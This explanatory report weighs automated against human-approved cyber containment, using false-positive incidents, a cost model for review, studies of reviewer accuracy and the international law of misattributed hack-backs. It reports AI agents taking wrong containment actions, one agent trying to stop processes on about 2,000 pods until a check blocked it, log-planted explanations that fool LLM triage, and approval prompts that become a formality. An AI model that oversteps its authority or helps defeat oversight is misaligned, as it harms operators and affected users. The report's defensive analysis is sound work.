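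Restricting a computer to its normal behaviour is a clever compromise, since a false alarm may not disrupt the user's work. It is weaker against state hackers who pose as administrators, because their activity may look normal. It can also block urgent work in an emergency. After a storm, for example, a power company's engineers will log in at unusual hours and from unusual places to reach equipment they rarely use.

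### When the detection is wrong

The best-documented mistakes are those by security companies that affected many customers at once. A company that wrongly isolates one laptop has little reason to announce it, so most small cases are probably missing from the public record. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which people often cite as an example, happened because a faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers. The software had not mistaken anything for an attack, so this was a different kind of failure.

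On April 21, 2010, McAfee sent out a new list of virus descriptions that caused its software to mistake svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, for a virus. The software removed the file, as it was built to do when it detected a virus, and computers lost their network connections and restarted repeatedly. The Associated Press reported that hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients who did not have serious injuries.

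McAfee soon withdrew the update and published a repair, but many of the affected computers were offline and could not download it, so technicians had to go from machine to machine. An action can be reversed only if whatever is needed to reverse it still works afterward, and a rule that disconnects computers can easily disconnect the people who would reconnect them.

In a more recent case, on April 20, 2025, administrators at many organisations found that Microsoft's login service, Entra, had flagged employees' passwords as leaked and locked the employees out. BleepingComputer's *Widespread Microsoft Entra lockouts tied to new security feature rollout* (2025) collected their reports, including one from a security provider that had received more than 20,000 leaked-password notices overnight. Microsoft explained that it had accidentally recorded some customers' login tokens, the data that keeps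 a person logged in. When it cancelled the tokens as a precaution, it also generated false warnings that the accounts might be compromised.

Several administrators had suspected a mistake because the accounts showed no other sign of intrusion. Requiring a second, independent signal before locking an account would have prevented most of the mistaken lockouts, but it would also have been slower to stop a thief who actually had the password.

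Neither case involved a state. The closest case with a state-linked indicator is Burlington Electric's laptop, which people disconnected by hand and the company could easily do without.

### Hospitals and industrial plants

In a hospital, both errors can hurt patients. The 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the HSE, is an example of software failing to block a threat. In March of that year, an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet. PwC's review, *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), found that antivirus software on that computer detected two well-known hacking tools on March 31. It blocked neither, because staff had set it to monitor only. The criminals launched their ransomware six weeks later, on May 14, and the HSE switched off its computer systems nationwide. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled appointments for weeks.

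Six weeks is ample time for human review, if somebody reviews the alert. In practice, the alternative to automatic action is often no action, and automation compares much better with that than with review by an attentive analyst.

But antivirus software can also interrupt care. A 2016 incident report to the US Food and Drug Administration describes a heart catheterisation in which the screen showing the patient's readings went black after antivirus software started a routine scan of the computer. The team waited about five minutes, with the patient sedated, while the system restarted, and then finished safely. The manufacturer had advised customers to exclude the relevant files from scanning. No false detection was involved, but isolating the computer by mistake could have caused the same delay or a longer one.

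Defenders usually exempt such machines from automatic isolation, but an intruder who reaches an exempt machine may be safer there than anywhere else on the network. A hospital can reduce this risk by putting critical devices on a separate part of the network and letting software close the connection to the rest. The intruder then loses the route to the devices while they keep working, provided staff have checked in advance that they can run without the connection.

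Industrial plants have a similar problem, except that physical processes continue when a computer goes offline. If software isolates the workstation an operator uses to monitor a boiler, the boiler keeps heating but the operator can no longer see the pressure. Well-designed plants have separate safety equipment for this, but a match to an old network address is a poor reason to depend on it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, advises plant owners to keep people responsible for safety and says that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions.

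Containment limited to office computers can also disrupt a plant. In May 2021, ransomware hit the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline as a precaution and took about five days to restart it. People made that decision in response to a real attack, and it may have been right given what they knew, but the containment caused most of the public disruption. At the invented power company, isolating one billing computer is a nuisance, but a rule that isolates the whole billing department could stop the company from trading power.

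### Watching a spy or evicting one

Blocking a spy can be a mistake even when the block is correct and harmless, because it can alert the spy before the defender has found every hidden way in, as Cisco Talos warned. The spy may then fight back. In 2017, Richard Ledgett, then deputy director of the US National Security Agency, described how hackers resisted eviction from a government network by setting up a new link to their malware each time the defenders cut the old one. The Washington Post reported that the network was the State Department's unclassified email system, that the hackers were Russian, and that the struggle took place in 2014 and lasted about 24 hours.

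Blocking can also reveal what the defender's government knows. Suppose an intelligence agency learns of several servers that a foreign service uses and gives their addresses to companies in confidence. If the companies' firewalls block all of them at once, the foreign service can see which servers are exposed and may work out how the agency found them. It could even have an infected machine try to connect to a new server to test whether that server is on the list. For confidential lists, it may be better to record matches without blocking the connections and let a person decide when to act. This argument is much weaker for a published list, since the hackers can read it too.

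Watching intruders before removing them also carries risks. In March 2014, the Department of Homeland Security told the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps the files from background checks on government employees, that hackers were in its network. OPM decided to watch them while it prepared to remove them all in one operation. According to *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the House oversight committee, a second intruder logged in with a contractor's password on May 7, while OPM was watching the first, and installed a backdoor. OPM carried out its planned eviction on May 27 but missed the second intruder, who stayed until April 2015. By then the hackers had taken the background-check records of 21.5 million people.

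This shows that defenders who watch one intruder can still miss others, and that an organisation should watch only if it has the staff to do it well. It does not prove that immediate eviction would have worked, since the second intruder might have got in anyway and a hasty eviction might have missed just as much. Most companies lack the staff to watch well, so early containment, together with a call to the national authorities, is probably the better choice for them, even against a spy.

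The low-regret method suits this problem, perhaps better than intended. An address that a spy is already using inside the network fails the quick test, so it is more likely to reach a person who can decide whether to watch the spy rather than block the address. Software that isolates computers has no such pause built in, so a company that wants one has to add it. It could, for instance, send cases involving espionage malware to a senior analyst unless files are being destroyed or stolen. How long the analyst may take depends on how much harm each hour of delay is expected to cause.

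### What governments advise

Two US agencies published slightly different advice on containment in the first week of December 2026. On December 1, CISA told organisations to designate people who may carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. Four days later, the FBI published *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title uses the US government's current term for AI, "super intelligence". The FBI wants core containment, such as revoking stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, to run automatically, with staff reviewing it afterwards.

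The FBI's notice also lists about 100 internet addresses and recommends that organisations investigate them before blocking them. Blocking an address is less drastic than isolating a computer, but the evidence for doing so is weaker. A company isolates a computer because the computer itself shows signs of compromise, whereas it blocks a listed address because somebody else once saw an attack come from there, and the address may have changed hands since. The low-regret method would meet much of this concern, because searching the company's own records is a form of vetting, even if no person does it.

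Britain's NCSC is more sceptical about letting AI take defensive action. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, published in September 2026, its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argues that attackers have a clear measure of success, because their malware either connects back to them or does not. Defenders often have no such signal, so it is hard to check automatically whether a defensive action worked. Attackers also lose little when an attack fails, whereas a bad firewall rule can bring down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon writes that some board members would see little difference between that outage and one caused by an attacker.

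In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports Chismon's conclusion that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it, and that AI agents cannot yet be relied on for defence. The argument is strongest for open-ended work such as rewriting firewall rules or installing patches. It is weaker for a narrow action such as blocking an unused address, where success is easy to define. The harms Chismon describes are also hypothetical, although the hospitals in the McAfee case experienced similar ones.

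The post lists five factors for judging whether to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Three actions at the invented power company rate roughly as follows on these factors.

| Factor | Block an address nobody uses | Isolate a billing computer | Isolate a control-room workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | One address | One employee | Everyone who depends on the equipment |
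| Impact of a mistake | Probably none | A few hours' lost work | Operators may lose sight of the equipment |
| Criticality | Low | Fairly low | High |
| Predictability | High | Fairly high | Depends on what the plant is doing |
| Reversibility | Delete the rule | Reconnect the computer | Reconnecting cannot undo what happened meanwhile |

Most engineers would accept automating the first action but not the third. Whether to automate the second depends on how good the detector is and whether someone is available to review its alerts.

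The predictability row is harder to fill in for AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint guidance document, would limit agents to low-risk tasks. In its summary of the guidance, the security news site CyberMaterial highlights two of the dangers, that agents may have too much access to other systems and that they may act faster than people can review. The same speed makes agents attractive for containment. The FBI adds a stricter condition, that internal AI tools that read untrusted outside material must be unable to change system settings without a person's approval. Under that rule, an agent that investigates phishing emails could gather evidence and recommend isolating a computer, but a person or a separate, simpler program would have to isolate it.

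The British government nevertheless plans to go much further. Its proposed Cyber Shield would use pairs of AI agents across government networks and critical infrastructure, one probing for weaknesses and the other defending in real time. The owners of each network would control the agents, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC, which has set no timeline, says some form of automated scanning of British networks already exists, but fully autonomous repair of weaknesses does not.

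Chismon was describing what works now, while Cyber Shield is partly a research programme, so the two conflict less than it seems. Security companies have raised more practical doubts. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Jepson of the testing company CybaVerse says that many British organisations are still breached through weak passwords and bad configuration, which an agent may not flag.

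Two of the planned functions deserve particular care because they would spread an error as quickly as a correct warning. The agents would share what they learn across organisations, and automated workflows could block known malicious domains nationwide. If a national system had automatically blocked everything on the Grizzly Steppe list, the whole country could have lost part of Yahoo's email service, and each company's analysts would have had to persuade someone else to restore it.

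## When human review is worth the delay

The NCSC's five factors help an engineer compare actions, but they do not settle when software should wait for a person. A rough calculation can, by setting the cost of a mistaken action against the cost of waiting. It needs six quantities:

- p is the chance that the activity is hostile.
- C is the cost of acting if the activity is harmless.
- H is the harm if the activity is hostile and nobody acts.
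- D is the harm an intruder does during the delay.
- s is the chance that the reviewer approves a correct action.
- f is the chance that the reviewer approves a wrong one.

If the software acts at once, it loses C whenever the activity is harmless, so the average cost is (1 − p)C. If it asks first and the activity is hostile, the company loses D when the reviewer approves and H when the reviewer refuses. If the activity is harmless, the company loses C when the reviewer approves and nothing otherwise. The average cost of asking is therefore p[sD + (1 − s)H] + (1 − p)fC. Leaving aside staff time, review is cheaper when:

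(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p[sD + (1 − s)H]

Human review is worth the delay when it prevents more damage from mistakes than it causes by delaying responses and rejecting correct ones.

Suppose p is 0.3, about what a match on a good list and one independent signal gave in the earlier example. The reviewer approves 95% of correct actions and 10% of wrong ones, the intruder does $2,000 of damage during the review, and an unstopped attack costs $50,000. The right side is then 0.3 × (0.95 × $2,000 + 0.05 × $50,000) = $1,320.

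Wrongly blocking an unused address might cost $10. The left side is then 0.7 × 0.9 × $10 = $6.30, so the software should act at once. Wrongly isolating a plant's control server might cost $500,000, which makes the left side $315,000, so the software should wait for human review. The two sides are equal when a mistake costs about $2,100. These figures are illustrative.

More than half of the $1,320 cost of review comes from correct actions that the reviewer refuses, so faster review would remove less than half of the cost. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) gives a similar rule for decisions about patients but assumes that the reviewer never errs. Here that assumption would cut the cost to $600 and make review look much better than it is.

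The rule also omits the option of leaving the activity alone. The next table adds that option and a billing computer that costs $1,000 to isolate by mistake.

| Action | Average cost of acting at once | Average cost of asking first | Average cost of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block an unused address | $7 | $1,321 | $15,000 |
| Isolate a billing computer | $700 | $1,390 | $15,000 |
| Isolate a plant's control server | $350,000 | $36,320 | $15,000 |

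For the control server, doing nothing is cheapest, because the reviewer still approves one in ten wrong isolations, at $500,000 each. Review would be worthwhile only if the reviewer approved fewer than 4% of wrong isolations. But an attack on a plant could easily cost $5 million instead of $50,000. Doing nothing would then cost $1.5 million on average and review about $111,000, making review the cheapest of the three options.

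### Where the calculation can mislead

Whether software should act alone depends heavily on p. In the earlier example, a match on the list alone was right 0.5% of the time, so software should act alone only if a mistake costs less than about $25. With a match and two independent signals, p was 98%, which raises the limit to about $240,000. An extra signal can therefore help more than a reviewer, provided it is independent.

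The software also has to report p correctly. If it reports 90% when the true figure is 30%, it will act without human review wherever a mistake costs less than $44,000, although the limit should be $2,100. Language models often make this kind of error. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, trained small models to sort security alerts, and the models stated 90% confidence in every answer, whether it was right or wrong.

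Each action also needs its own p, because a model can be certain, and right, that an attack is under way and still isolate the wrong computer. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) tested four leading models of the time on 40 simulated intrusions each. Whenever the models acted, they correctly identified the real threat, but they also took at least one wrong containment action in 45% to 82.5% of the intrusions, depending on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the highest rate and typically began containment at about the fourth of 15 steps. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest and waited until about the eleventh. The instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged the models to use them, and newer models may show more restraint.

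Losses are harder to estimate than probabilities. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) proposes a rule without a reviewer, under which software contains an attack once its probability passes a threshold. Using figures from a study of the casino company MGM Resorts, it puts the cost of containment at $15 million, the expected loss at $92.58 million and the chance that the exploit works at about 74%:

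15 ÷ (0.739 × 92.58) ≈ 0.219

The software's threshold for acting would be 21.9%. Halving the expected loss would double the threshold to 44%, and at an expected loss of $20 million the threshold would exceed 100%, so the software would never act. The loss estimate is not precise enough to justify a figure as exact as 21.9%.

Rare disasters make C harder to estimate. If wrongly isolating a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $100 million accident, that adds $100 to C, which hardly matters. A chance of one in 10,000 adds $10,000, which is enough to require review in the example. A plant that has never had such an accident cannot tell from its own records which figure is right. Limiting what the software may act on is more sensible here than trying to improve the estimate.

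A company may also fail to count harm to others, such as the hospital patients affected in the McAfee case. This omission can favour either automated response or human review, since an intruder the company fails to stop may go on to attack its customers.

Mistakes can also happen all at once. A company can probably absorb 5,000 wrong isolations at $1,000 each over many years, but if one bad rule causes them all in a morning, its technicians cannot reach every machine and the cost per machine rises. Anthropic had a similar near miss when an AI agent tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units that run software on its computing clusters, and an automated check blocked the command. A simple protection is to let a rule isolate a limited number of computers by itself, such as ten an hour, and require a person's approval for more.

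A state label can change the values people enter for D and H, although it does not change p. If they believe the intruder is a patient spy, they may set D near zero and accept a long review. If the label is wrong and the intruder is a ransomware gang, the gang may complete its attack before the review ends. The rule also leaves out the downside of alerting a real spy too early.

### How well reviewers perform

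Human review can help only with alerts that someone reads. Canale simulated a large company's network, modelled on Google's published infrastructure. Simple detection rules found 73% of the attacks but produced 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, the rules found 1%. Methods that combined weak signals about the same person or machine found about half the attacks with a limit of ten false alarms a day. But that share fell by half when the network grew tenfold and the limit stayed the same.

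*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) uses the share of alerts that nobody decides on as one measure of alert fatigue. For those alerts s is zero, and the company suffers the full harm of doing nothing while believing it has a review process. The antivirus alerts at Ireland's health service were effectively in this position.

Analysts can get through more alerts by spending less time on each, but they lose some accuracy. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, gave 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students 16 simulated alerts each, with advice from an AI. Participants took 17 to 21 seconds per alert on average, roughly the pace needed to check all 1,000 daily matches in the earlier example. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with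 only a written explanation, which novices tended to trust too much, and 82% when they saw the confidence and could also open a written explanation. The study is small, but the differences in accuracy are large enough to suggest that screen design matters.

*SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) reports that experienced analysts working under ordinary conditions recognise about 85–90% of real attacks and reject 70–80% of false alarms. These figures are approximate and come from security teams' operational data, not an experiment. In the rule's terms, s is about 0.85–0.9 and f is about 0.2–0.3, so the example assumed a more accurate reviewer than these figures suggest.

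People can also defer to a machine when they would have been right without it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared how 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 702 young members of the public, who had taken the same test earlier, identified aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. When an algorithm's advice was wrong, cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8% of cases and the public in 18%. Both groups also failed to take up correct advice in about 45% of all rounds, although this may partly reflect confidence in their first answer. Reviewers who distrust good advice lower s, which can be as harmful as a high f.

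In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathology experts to abandon a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this kind of deference and four that did not. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, which is encouraging for security teams.

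The best evidence that analysts filter an AI's advice comes from a university's security team. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that investigated alerts and drafted reports. They examined 108 alerts that six experienced analysts handled with it between April and July 2026. The analysts used at least part of the draft for 91% of the alerts, but accepted its verdict for only 67% and its recommended action for 69%. In the 34 cases where they did not accept the recommended action, they removed it and filed the report with no action.

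Local knowledge explains many of these changes. Fifteen alerts that the assistant rated uncertain were about a tool that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, and the analysts closed them as harmless. The tool looks suspicious in most offices but is ordinary on a network full of students. In another case, the assistant reported malware on a computer because the alert's background notes mentioned that malware, and the analyst closed it as harmless. However, Banstola and colleagues did not have anyone independently check the verdicts, and the analysts chose which alerts to give the assistant. The analysts also never recommended stronger action than the assistant had. A team that only removes actions will have a low f, but it may also be rejecting some that were needed.

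Results are much less encouraging when people approve the actions of general-purpose AI agents. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people whose approval was required for every action allowed 40% of the actions that overreached, while 94% of the requested actions went ahead. Excluding a harmless call to an airport, which nearly everyone approved, they allowed 32% of the actions that overreached.

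Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a larger test. Claude Code is an AI tool that writes software and runs commands, and it used to ask users to approve many of those commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company, which replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

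Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing approval with the automated check, and the testers were not risking their own work. But its data from real users suggest a similar habit. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, most of which are probably safe, but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval. People seem to review properly when they can judge the question and are not asked every minute.

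### When approval becomes a formality

The value of an approval depends on how much more often the reviewer approves correct actions than wrong ones. In the example, an action has a 30% chance of being right before review. The next table shows how far approval by each of several reviewers raises that chance, and how harmful a mistake must be for review to be better than acting at once. The table uses the midpoints of Begimher and colleagues' ranges. Anthropic did not measure the testers' approval rate for correct actions in this way, so the table assumes 95%.

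| Reviewer | Approves correct actions (s) | Approves wrong actions (f) | Chance that an approved action is right | Ask first if a mistake costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in the example | 95% | 10% | 80% | $2,100 |
| Experienced analysts (Begimher and colleagues) | 87.5% | 25% | 60% | $4,600 |
| People approving each action (Yan) | 94% | 40% | 50% | $3,500 |
| Paid testers (Anthropic) | 95% | 86% | 32% | $13,900 |
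| The same testers after 50 requests | 95% | 95% | 30% | $37,700 |

Approval is a formality when f is nearly as high as s, because the reviewer then approves wrong actions almost as often as right ones. The change is gradual, but once f passes about 80%, approval raises the 30% chance by less than four percentage points. The analysts approve fewer wrong actions than Yan's participants, but their threshold is higher because they also miss more attacks, and each missed attack costs $50,000.

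A bad reviewer can still be better than none when mistakes are very expensive. Even the tired testers would prevent 5% of the wrong isolations of the $500,000 server, which is worth more than the delay. But they would still approve the other 95%, so the company would do better not to let the software propose isolating the server on such weak evidence.

These comparisons are rough, because none of the studies planted wrong containment actions in the queue of a working security team. Trained analysts probably refuse dangerous requests more often than paid testers do, but they work shifts longer than any of these tests.

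Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people wrongly defer to automation more often when it is consistently accurate. If 99 of every 100 proposed isolations are correct, a reviewer who approves everything may go months before a mistake shows that the habit is dangerous. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found a similar concern among practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, for which they interviewed 25 people from security teams at 17 organisations. Most of them rejected language models for detecting and analysing attacks, and they worried that relying too much on the models would lead them to miss real attacks.

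An attacker can also raise f by setting off harmless alarms until analysts stop reading closely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks on people who supervise AI agents. Some attacks would also use harmless-looking summaries to win approval.

### Better requests and fewer of them

Some weaknesses in human review come from how software asks for approval. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reported incidents involving AI agents and users' files, weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends that requests show whether the user can undo the action. For a containment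 request, that would mean showing who loses access, for how long and how to restore it, along with the evidence.

Reviewers do better if they form their own view first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews experiments in which people relied less on a machine when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. Deciding first takes time, so it suits decisions about a control server better than decisions about a list of addresses. Refusing a recommended action should also be as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

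A company can also reserve human review for cases where it could change the decision. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) works out which cases to send to people when they can review only a fixed number. If all errors are equally costly and the probabilities are accurate, people should review the cases whose probability, p, is closest to 50%. Unequal costs shift the range of probabilities that justify review. For an action whose mistakes cost $5,000, the example's figures favour review when p is between about 1% and 51%. For the $500,000 control server, the range is 52% to 99%.

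Deciding in advance which types of action need human review helps less than one might expect. Yan asked a third group to set standing rules for four types of action, such as spending money or deleting something, before the simulated day began. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the unauthorised actions referred to them. Overall, they blocked fewer unauthorised actions than the people who reviewed every action individually. Security engineers who write playbooks know far more about their systems, but they can also put off a hard decision by writing "ask an analyst" into the rule.

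### Acting first and checking later

Many containment actions do not need prior approval if the company can limit how long a mistake lasts. Suppose wrongly isolating a computer costs $100 an hour, and nobody notices until Monday, 60 hours later. The mistake costs $6,000, so a person should have approved the isolation first. If the isolation ends automatically after eight hours, the mistake costs $800, and the software can act without waiting for approval.

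A time limit on isolation also releases computers that an intruder really controls. Someone has to check them before the eight hours are up, or the software has to extend the isolation when it finds more evidence. Time limits work better for blocked IP addresses, since the hackers may have moved on by then and a stale block mostly harms the next customer to get the address.

The software could end a mistake sooner by automatically undoing its last action when it detects signs of trouble, such as 50 employees losing access to the same service within a minute. This works well for obvious mistakes, like blocking part of Yahoo's email service, but badly for less noticeable ones that affect one person. An attacker who learned what triggers the reversal could also use it to lift a correct block. The undo command must also reach the machine, which was impossible for many computers in the McAfee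 case.

A system can also announce an action and give people a short time to cancel it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a window of about 30 seconds for medium-risk actions. That is longer than the 27 seconds it took the fastest intruder CrowdStrike observed to reach a second computer. At night, there may also be nobody available to cancel the action. A cancellation window is most useful during the day, for actions that a system administrator could immediately recognise as a mistake.

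Checking a random sample of automated actions afterwards takes the least staff time. If 1% of a rule's blocks are wrong, an analyst who checks 100 random ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and checking 300 raises that to 95%. The analyst can then correct the rule, which may prevent hundreds of similar mistakes. But sampling doesn't help a person whose account the software wrongly disabled unless that account is in the sample. It works well for supervising thousands of low-impact blocks, but not for actions such as isolating a system, which are disruptive and may happen only five times a year.

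When an action needs approval, ready-made recommendations like those Watson proposes can reduce D. Watson reports that they have made security teams more efficient, even though a person still decides.

A second AI could also do the review, and it would not get tired. In 794 simulated cases, Begimher and colleagues' agent recognised 97% of the attacks and rejected 73% of the false alarms. It did better than their analysts on attacks and about as well on false alarms. They work for Amazon Web Services, which built both the agent and the test. The language models in Canale's study did much worse on attacks. They removed about 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. False explanations that attackers planted in the logs made the models dismiss more alerts.

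Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, so 80% of the detected attacks reached a person whatever the model concluded. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in three simulated networks, but it dismissed four in three new networks. Anthropic similarly recommends that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves when they use its automated check.

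All of these alternatives work only if the company can see and undo its mistakes. It can't reliably do either on a server in another country, so a person's approval beforehand may be the only check. The law often requires a government's approval to act on such a server as well.

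## The law on hitting back at the wrong state

If a government's software disables a server in another country, the government is responsible for it under international law, whether or not an official approved the action. The main rules are in the Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, which the UN's International Law Commission finished in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the Articles as binding custom, although the Articles are not a treaty. A state is responsible for an act that is legally its own and breaches an obligation to another state.

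### When an act is legally a state's own

Legal attribution is stricter than the kinds discussed so far. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from technical attribution, which traces an attack to machines and methods, and from political attribution, in which a government publicly names a culprit. A public accusation does not by itself entitle a government to take countermeasures.

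A state is most clearly responsible for an act by one of its own organs, such as its army or an intelligence service. It is responsible even if the organ disobeyed orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military officer who uses official systems to shut down another country's power grid without permission. The state is not responsible if an officer uses such systems purely to commit crimes for private gain.

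A state is responsible for what private hackers do if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) requires "effective control" of the specific operation. Funding the hackers, giving them tools, sheltering them or encouraging them is not enough. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test of "overall control", but the ICJ rejected it, and that test suits organised armed groups better than loose networks of hackers. A state can also become responsible afterwards if it clearly adopts the hackers' conduct as its own.

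The label on a state-linked indicator usually falls well short of this standard. "Iranian-affiliated", the FBI's term for the hackers behind the 2026 attacks on industrial computers, could describe a group that Iran's government merely tolerates. Even strong evidence that a group serves a state would not be enough without proof that the state controlled the particular operation. The break-in at Hugging Face would not count as an American act, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that an official told it to attack anyone.

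A state cannot escape responsibility for a cyber operation by arguing that its software chose the target. Schmitt (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention*, explains that a military unit's operation is legally attributed to its state even if the unit could not have foreseen what its software would do.

### Whether breaking into a foreign computer is unlawful

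Containment rarely conflicts with these rules. Haataja (2024), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, explains that a state may block hostile traffic from abroad because the block has no effects in another country. The block remains lawful even if the blocklist names the wrong state.

A hack-back, in which the defender breaks into the machine an attack came from, has effects abroad, and governments disagree about when it is unlawful. In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, argued that international law contains no separate rule against violating another state's sovereignty by cyber means. On this view, a hack-back is unlawful only if it coerces the other state in matters that are its own to decide, or breaks another rule such as the ban on force. Schmitt says that France, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic, Austria and Switzerland do treat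 sovereignty as a separate rule, and finds their position easier to defend. NATO's doctrine also treats it as a rule, although Britain entered a reservation.

States that accept the rule still disagree about the threshold. Haataja reports that the French and Iranian positions suggest any unauthorised entry into their systems would be a violation, while New Zealand holds that not every intrusion is. Suppose the power company's government traces the attack to a server in an innocent country, and its software breaks in and copies the connection log without doing damage. This is probably lawful on the British view, but it breaks the law on the French view. Software that is meant to be lawful everywhere therefore has to follow the strictest view.

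Good intentions are seldom a defence. Haataja notes that a state can violate another state's sovereignty or the ban on force by accident, for example if its software spreads further than planned. Only the rule against intervention requires intent to coerce.

### What makes a countermeasure lawful

A state whose response would otherwise be unlawful can try to justify it as a countermeasure. Stroppa sets out the conditions:

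- Another state has committed an unlawful act that injured the responding state.
- The countermeasure targets that state.
- Its purpose is to make that state stop or make amends, and it ends when the state does so.
- It is proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It does not involve force or violate human rights.
- The injured state has first called on the other to stop, given notice of the countermeasure and offered to negotiate.

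The last condition is difficult to meet for software that responds within seconds. Under the Articles, a state may skip the notice and the offer to negotiate if it urgently needs to protect its rights. Stroppa reads this exception narrowly and thinks the state must still call on the other state to stop. Most authorities agree that this demand is mandatory, but a few scholars doubt that custom requires it. Urgency also depends on the circumstances of each case, so a government could not declare in advance that every cyberattack is urgent and would have to explain each time why it could not wait.

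A program could easily send the demand, but it would first have to identify the right government at the point when the evidence is weakest. A countermeasure meant to secure reparation can wait until investigators have finished, but then an automatic response has little advantage, because speed is useful mainly while the attack is still under way.

Some governments, including those of Brazil, China and Cuba, are cautious about applying the law of countermeasures to cyber operations. Estonia is more permissive than most and argues that states that were not attacked may take countermeasures to help one that was. France rejects this view, and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. If Estonia's view prevailed, one false attribution could lead several governments to act against the same innocent state.

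### How State A frames State C

*Scenario 21*, a legal exercise from NATO's affiliated cyber centre, CCDCOE, describes a false flag attack. In the scenario as it stood in July 2024, State A wants its rival, State C, blamed for an attack on State B. State A's intelligence service knocks out computers that control B's power grid, causing local blackouts and disrupting online government services in some regions for about a week. It builds the malware from code and methods that point to C. B's own intelligence appears to confirm the false trail. B publicly denounces C, then attacks C's electricity distribution authority, causing a nationwide blackout in C.

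State B is responsible for that blackout, even though A deceived it. B's attack cannot be a lawful countermeasure because C had done nothing unlawful to B. The test is objective, so it depends on what C did, not what B believed. CCDCOE quotes the International Law Commission's commentary that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril" if its view turns out to be unfounded. CCDCOE adds that this holds even if the state correctly applied a standard of reasonableness in making the attribution.

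Mistake of fact is no excuse either. According to CCDCOE's *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, the Articles list the circumstances that justify an otherwise unlawful act, and error is not among them. None of those circumstances depends on what the state believed. A few writers have suggested that mistake should be an excuse, often without developing the argument. Hernández Páez (2024), in *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law*, finds many cases of states breaking the law unintentionally and describes the law of state responsibility as apparently silent on the consequences. The strict rule has a sound rationale because C is innocent and B chose to take the risk, although that silence could be read as a gap.

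Under the recognised rules, State A is responsible for its own attack on B but not for B's attack on C. A state can share responsibility for another's unlawful act if it knowingly assists, directs and controls, or coerces the other state. CCDCOE finds that none of these applies. A did not assist B, because B did not know where the attack came from or what A intended. A did not control or coerce B, which remained free not to retaliate. Deceiving another state into breaking the law is not a separate offence either. A general principle forbids states to let their territory be used to harm others, but it is not yet a binding rule in cyberspace, so A could not have broken it.

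This result is uncomfortable because A, which planned the affair, owes C nothing for the blackout. C can demand reparation from B, and if B refuses, C may be entitled to take its own countermeasures. A would then have set B and C against each other while being legally responsible for only one attack.

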